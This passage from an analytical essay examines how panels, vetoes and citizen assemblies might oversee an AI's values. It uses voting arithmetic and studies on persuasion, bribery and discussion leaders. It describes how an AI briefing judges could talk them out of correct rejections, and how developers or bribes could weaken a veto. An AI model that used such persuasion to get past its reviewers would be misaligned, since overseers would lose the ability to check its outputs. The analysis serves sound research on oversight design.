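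Another reply is that a real assembly doesn't provide everyone's consent either, as Lafont points out in objecting to binding assemblies. But its members are people who can refuse for reasons nobody predicted and explain themselves afterwards. Leike counts the absence of human participants as a major drawback for legitimacy. He adds that if a simulated assembly made a bad decision, people could debug the system but would have nobody to blame.

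People could agree in advance to let a model represent them. On Habermolt, users can read, rewrite or withdraw what their agents have written, and a weekly email shows them a contribution that may have misrepresented them. Low and colleagues contrast this with ordinary simulations, in which the people represented cannot correct what a model attributes to them. However, Habermolt's agents can join discussions without their users' knowledge, so a user who doesn't object may not have read the email.

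Accepting a decision is different from consenting to it. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent, the willingness of people who don't get their way to accept the result as legitimate. In an experiment with 181 people on subjects such as raising the minimum wage, some participants explored a display that showed AI predictions of other people's positions and recordings of those people describing their experiences. All participants faced decisions that went against their preferences, but those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more.

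The AI had conducted the interviews and predicted the positions, but the voices and experiences came from real people, so the experiment did not test invented ones. A simulated assembly could produce equally moving stories, but listeners who learned that nobody had lived them would have good reason to feel deceived.

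## How often each design would err or be captured

Suppose a judge who inspects an AI's outputs rejects 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 20% of the good ones. Working alone, this judge errs 20% of the time, whichever kind of output arrives. If five such judges vote independently and the majority decides, the panel errs only when at least three of them do. The chance of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

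so the majority errs 5.8% of the time, less than a third as often as one judge.

If each of the five holds a veto instead, a bad output passes only when all five miss it, which happens 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But a good output also needs all five approvals, so the panel blocks 67% of good outputs (1 − 0.8⁵).

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed this trade-off for organisations that have to accept or reject projects. Requiring more approvals always lets fewer bad projects through and blocks more good ones. For the five judges, the possible rules are:

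| Approvals needed | Bad outputs that pass | Good outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

The top row covers a developer who can take a refused output to one judge after another until somebody approves it. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a polyarchy. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), they concluded that polyarchies do better under the more plausible conditions. That may well be right for an economy, where a failed project mostly hurts its backers, but a mistake in a powerful AI's values would hurt everyone.

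The bottom row also describes a chain of judges in which each one sees only what the previous one approved. A chain makes the same errors as five vetoes but takes less work, because a bad output goes through only 1.25 reviews on average before a judge stops it. A chain of four judges would approve only 41% of good outputs. In Ireland, a proposal also went through four stages, which were an assembly, a parliamentary committee, the government and the voters, but the comparison is rough because the politicians could also change the proposal.

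### How much worse is a false approval?

Moving from three required approvals to four changes the result only for outputs that get exactly three. A bad output gets exactly three 5.1% of the time and a good one 20.5%. If good and bad outputs are equally common, the stricter rule blocks four additional good outputs for each additional bad one. It is worth adopting only if a false approval does more than four times as much harm as a false rejection. By the same reasoning, moving from four approvals to five is worth it only if a false approval does more than 64 times as much harm.

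A majority vote is therefore probably the best rule for an ordinary chatbot answer, where neither mistake is much worse than the other. For Yudkowsky's single, irreversible launch, a false approval could easily be more than 64 times as bad as a delay, which would justify giving each of the five judges a veto. The ratio might be lower than that if a refusal lets a careless rival launch first.

The cut-offs also depend on how common bad outputs are. If only one in ten is bad, they rise from 4 and 64 to 36 and 576, because the stricter rule has many more good outputs to block. With five vetoes, 86% of the outputs the panel refused would then be good. Developers who discovered this could reasonably conclude that the veto was broken and switch it off, as the team does in Cederborg's scenario. Even a veto that is very good at stopping bad outputs may therefore be switched off before it stops one.

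### A briefing that misleads everyone

Supporters of public input use Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that a larger group can make up for less expertise. A majority vote of nine ordinary people who are each right 70% of the time is about as reliable as one expert who is right 90% of the time. If 99 people voted independently and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would err less than once in a billion decisions.

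That last figure is not credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* rejects as untenable the idea that huge groups are infallible. Even people who vote in secret and never speak to one another have usually seen the same evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that shared evidence limits the accuracy that the Condorcet jury theorem promises for large juries. In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the hair as well as anyone could, but the hair is still misleading. As the jury grows, its chance of being right can approach only the chance that the evidence points to the truth.

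Suppose one bad output in ten comes with a briefing so misleading that every judge approves it. These are the rates of false approval:

| Who decides | Judges err independently | One briefing in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 28% |
| Majority of 5 | 5.8% | 15% |
| Majority of 99 | almost 0% | 10% |
| 5 judges with a veto each | 0.03% | 10% |

Adding members or requiring more approvals can't bring the rate below 10%, because in that 10% of cases nobody votes no. Briefing panels separately can lower it further. Suppose two panels of five each decide by majority, their briefers make independent mistakes, and an output needs both panels' approval. Each panel passes 15% of bad outputs, so only 2.3% get past both. However, the two panels together block 11% of good outputs, compared with 5.8% for a single panel. A developer with ten judges would therefore usually do better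 to split them into two panels than to keep them in one, provided that the two briefers don't rely on the same source.

Shared error can also make unanimous approval less reliable than a split vote. If half of all outputs are bad, 23% of those that all five judges approve are bad, because a misleading briefing leads every judge to approve. Only 1.4% of those approved four to one are bad, since a dissent means the briefing didn't mislead everyone. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, had a similar rule that freed a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

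According to the encyclopedia, people who deliberate share their sources, so each of them knows more but their votes depend more on the same information. An assembly whose members have talked for months may therefore judge better than the arithmetic implies, but its members may also be more likely to be wrong together.

All these calculations, like Condorcet's theorem, assume that there is a right answer. For a question of value, the encyclopedia suggests that a standard society had settled on before the vote would be enough to serve as one. In practice, though, often nobody has said what the judges should look for. If one reviewer rejects policies that would leave a household without water and another rejects policies that most residents dislike, they could disagree without either making a mistake.

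### Judges briefed by an AI

An AI could supply the misleading briefing itself, and experiments suggest it would be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

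The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did, while the AI raised it by about 13. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

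The AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since had about eight hours of coaching. This suggests that limiting how much an AI can write is an easy precaution when it briefs a panel. The limit removes the AI's advantage over good human persuaders but not its influence, and it may also cut facts the panel needs.

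The policies in those experiments had no correct answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions on physics, probability, logic and facts that did have correct answers. Students answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, with 420 students, the last discussion was always about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

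| How often the AI talked students out of the correct answer | It had been right four times | It had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to distrust an AI that kept misleading them only if they received feedback. Among those who received none, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, which used questions the students were unsure about, the AI persuaded about 90% of those without feedback, regardless of its record.

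A Last Judge would be like the students without feedback, because nobody can look up whether a predicted future is good. Drug committee members are somewhat better off, since they sometimes learn years later how a drug turned out.

Suppose an AI argues for a bad output and talks each judge out of a correct rejection 48% of the time. A judge who would otherwise reject 80% of bad outputs then rejects only 0.8 × 0.52 = 42%. Because each judge is now wrong more often than right, adding judges makes a majority vote worse. A majority of five passes 65% of bad outputs, and a majority of 99 passes about 95%. If any one of five judges can veto, only 7% pass. The 48% is only an illustration, since a quiz for students differs greatly from a decision about an AI's values. Still, a large assembly's vote could go from very reliable to nearly useless if an AI briefed all its members.

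In the first discussions, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students had been confident about those questions, and people who know something about a subject seem to be harder to mislead. A one-line hint from the AI was also less persuasive than a conversation, at 17% against 42%. Similarly, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that AI conversations changed political opinions significantly more than written AI messages. Giving judges a short document from the AI would therefore be safer than letting them chat with it.

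Asking the AI to explain itself may not help a judge spot its errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether eight AI answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Those who saw the AI's reasoning, or an explanation it wrote afterwards, accepted more answers, including more wrong ones. Each condition had only 25 people, so the study needs repeating, but the result supports Arbital's worry about a judge who asks an AI why a shocking future is good.

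### Approving despite doubts

The calculations so far assume that judges vote for what they believe. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that when a verdict must be unanimous, jurors who only want the right verdict may have a reason to vote against what they believe.

The same argument applies to five judges who each hold a veto. A judge's vote changes the result only if the other four approve, because otherwise the output fails anyway. So a judge with doubts should decide as if the other four had approved. If good and bad outputs are equally common and the others vote honestly, four approvals make the odds 4⁴ = 256 to 1 that the output is good. The judge's own doubt divides these odds by four, to 64 to 1. Unless a false approval is more than 64 times as bad as a false rejection, the judge should approve against their own opinion.

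If all five judges reason like this, their approvals are much weaker evidence that an output is good. Suppose passing a bad output is as harmful as blocking a good one. In the only stable pattern where the judges all behave alike and still use their own impressions, each judge who doubts an output approves it anyway about 56% of the time. The panel then passes 11% of bad outputs and blocks 37% of good ones. If the judges instead voted honestly and the majority decided, both error rates would be 5.8%.

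Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real jurors can talk before they vote, and that failure to agree usually leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Either feature can make honest voting each juror's best strategy, and requiring unanimity can then produce the fewest errors. Discussion helps because a doubter no longer has to guess what the others noticed. A panel of veto-holders should therefore probably discuss an output before voting on it, though this makes it easier for one confident member to mislead the rest.

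The temptation also disappears when a false approval is more than 64 times as bad as a false rejection, which is exactly when five vetoes are the best rule for these judges. Few people do this calculation, but a busy member of a large panel could easily assume that someone else would have noticed a serious problem.

### What a bad fallback makes people accept

A veto affects what the developer proposes as well as what happens to the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard model, in which an agenda-setter makes a proposal and the other side can only accept it or take the fallback.

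Suppose a reviewer thinks that farms should get 40% of a region's water, and dislikes too much and too little equally. The developer wants farms to get as much as possible. The reviewer will accept any share that is no further from 40% than the fallback is:

| Farms' share after a refusal | Largest share the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|
| 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 0% | 80% |

The reviewer's opinion is the same in every row, but a developer who knows that opinion can move the result further from it when the fallback is worse.

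The number of reviewers who must approve a proposal also matters. Suppose five reviewers want farms to get 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and the fallback is 10%. If each accepts any share that is no further from their preference than the fallback is, they will accept up to 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% respectively. The developer can then get up to 70% approved if it needs a majority, but only 30% if each reviewer has a veto. Individual vetoes give much better protection against an aggressive proposal, but they also let the reviewer who wants the lowest share for farms set the limit for the other four.

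School districts in Oregon had to ask voters to approve part of their spending. Until 1987, a refusal often left a district with little or no money for that part. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts spend at least as much as in the previous year if voters refused. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the consequences of a refusal as a threat.

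A veto over an AI's values is most useful when a tolerable older system can keep running after the veto. The developer usually controls whether it can. A developer could therefore weaken the veto by retiring the old system before the vote, without changing any rules or bribing anyone.

A worse fallback also changes which voting rule is best, because it makes false rejections more harmful. If a false approval does 100 times as much harm as a false rejection, each of the five judges should have a veto. If a worse fallback lowers that ratio to 20, requiring four approvals out of five is better.

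### Buying judges

A company that wants a bad output approved needs to bribe only one person if there is a single decider. With five judges, the effect of each bribe depends on the rule:

| Judges bribed to approve | Bad output passes, majority rule | Bad output passes, a veto for each judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 18% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 4% |
| 4 | 100% | 20% |
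| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Bribing even a minority of the judges can help the company, because it may then need only one or two honest mistakes from the others. Where each judge has a veto, the last one approached can demand a very high price, since the other four bribes achieve little without that judge's vote.

Somebody who wants to block a good output has an easier job. If every judge has a veto, bribing one judge is enough. Under majority rule, one bribe raises the chance of blocking the output only from 5.8% to 18%. If each of the five judges has a 5% chance of working for the same outsider, the outsider has a 23% chance of controlling at least one veto, but only a 0.1% chance of controlling a majority. Giving every judge a veto therefore protects against a company trying to launch something dangerous, but makes it easier for a competitor to stop the project.

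Large assemblies are also harder to bribe in secret. If each person approached has a 10% chance of reporting the offer, a company has a 90% chance of secretly bribing a single decider. The chance is 73% for three members of a panel and 0.5% for 50 members of a 99-person assembly.

This advantage applies only to buying members one at a time. Whoever appoints, recruits or briefs them can influence many at once, as the recruiter who found seven of Ireland's assembly members could have done. A company could also plant one persuasive member instead of bribing many. In a field experiment in Myanmar, researchers randomly assigned trade union leaders to workers' discussions of the minimum wage, and the leaders built agreement around the union's preferred policy. Financial ties can also sway members' decisions without a bribe, as the votes on US drug committees suggest.

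### Students, discussion leaders and villagers

Experiments on group decisions can test some of these assumptions. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, gave Princeton students two tasks, which they did individually and in groups of five. In one, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that began half red and half blue. At an unannounced point the mixture changed to 70% one colour and 30% the other, and the students had to notice the change and say which colour had become more common. In the other, they played central bankers, setting interest rates to steer a simulated economy.

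The published version, *Are two heads better than one?*, reports that groups made better decisions on average than individuals in both tasks and were no slower, whether they decided by majority or had to be unanimous. The groups did not just copy their average, median or best member, so something in their discussions seems to have helped. Groups with a designated leader did no better in a later version of the experiment.

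These results support using a panel rather than a single judge to spot a malfunction, since that question has a right answer, as the change in the urn did. They also suggest that a unanimity rule need not cause deadlock when members share a goal and can talk. They are much weaker evidence about choosing between farmers and villagers, where the members would want different things and would have no score to show how well they had done.

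Real assemblies usually have someone leading their discussions. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state, in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*. Citizens across the country met to discuss how the government should use the money it expected from oil. The researchers assigned discussion leaders to meetings at random, so if the meetings' conclusions differed consistently from one leader to another, the leaders were probably the cause. On many questions, who led the discussion accounted for more than a third of the variation between meetings.

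That is a large effect, and it occurred without anyone bribing the leaders. It makes the disputes over steering in British Columbia and France more worrying, because a government that wanted a particular answer could choose the leaders while still selecting the members by lottery.

A later experiment in Tanzania had a different result. After the country discovered large natural gas reserves, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss how to use the revenue, with nationally recognised experts taking part. Deliberation increased support for several cautious policies, such as independent oversight and limits on government borrowing. The researchers found no sign that facilitators or other group members had influenced the answers.

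So leaders don't always matter. The difference may be because the experts in Tanzania gave every group the same information, which left less for a facilitator to add. If so, the organisers reduced the risk from facilitators but increased the risk from experts, whose mistakes would have reached every group. An assembly on an AI's values could limit both risks by rotating its facilitators at random and using more than one team of experts.

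Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, tested whether it matters if people decide for themselves. He randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects, such as roads and water supplies, either at meetings of representatives or by direct vote. About 80% of villagers took part in the direct votes, roughly twenty times as many as normally came to a meeting.

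The direct vote made villagers much more satisfied. They also knew more about the project, expected to gain more from it and were more willing to contribute to it. The choice of method had much less effect on which projects the villages chose, although there was some evidence that women chose projects in poorer areas more often under a direct vote.

The experiment is good evidence that a vote can increase legitimacy in the empirical sense without changing the decision much. An AI developer could probably make people more willing to accept a sound set of values by letting them vote on it, but a vote might do the same for a bad set, particularly if the developer had written all the options. Villagers know which road floods and can see afterwards whether the new road was worth building. People voting on an AI's values would have neither advantage, so their satisfaction would be weaker evidence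 that they had chosen well.
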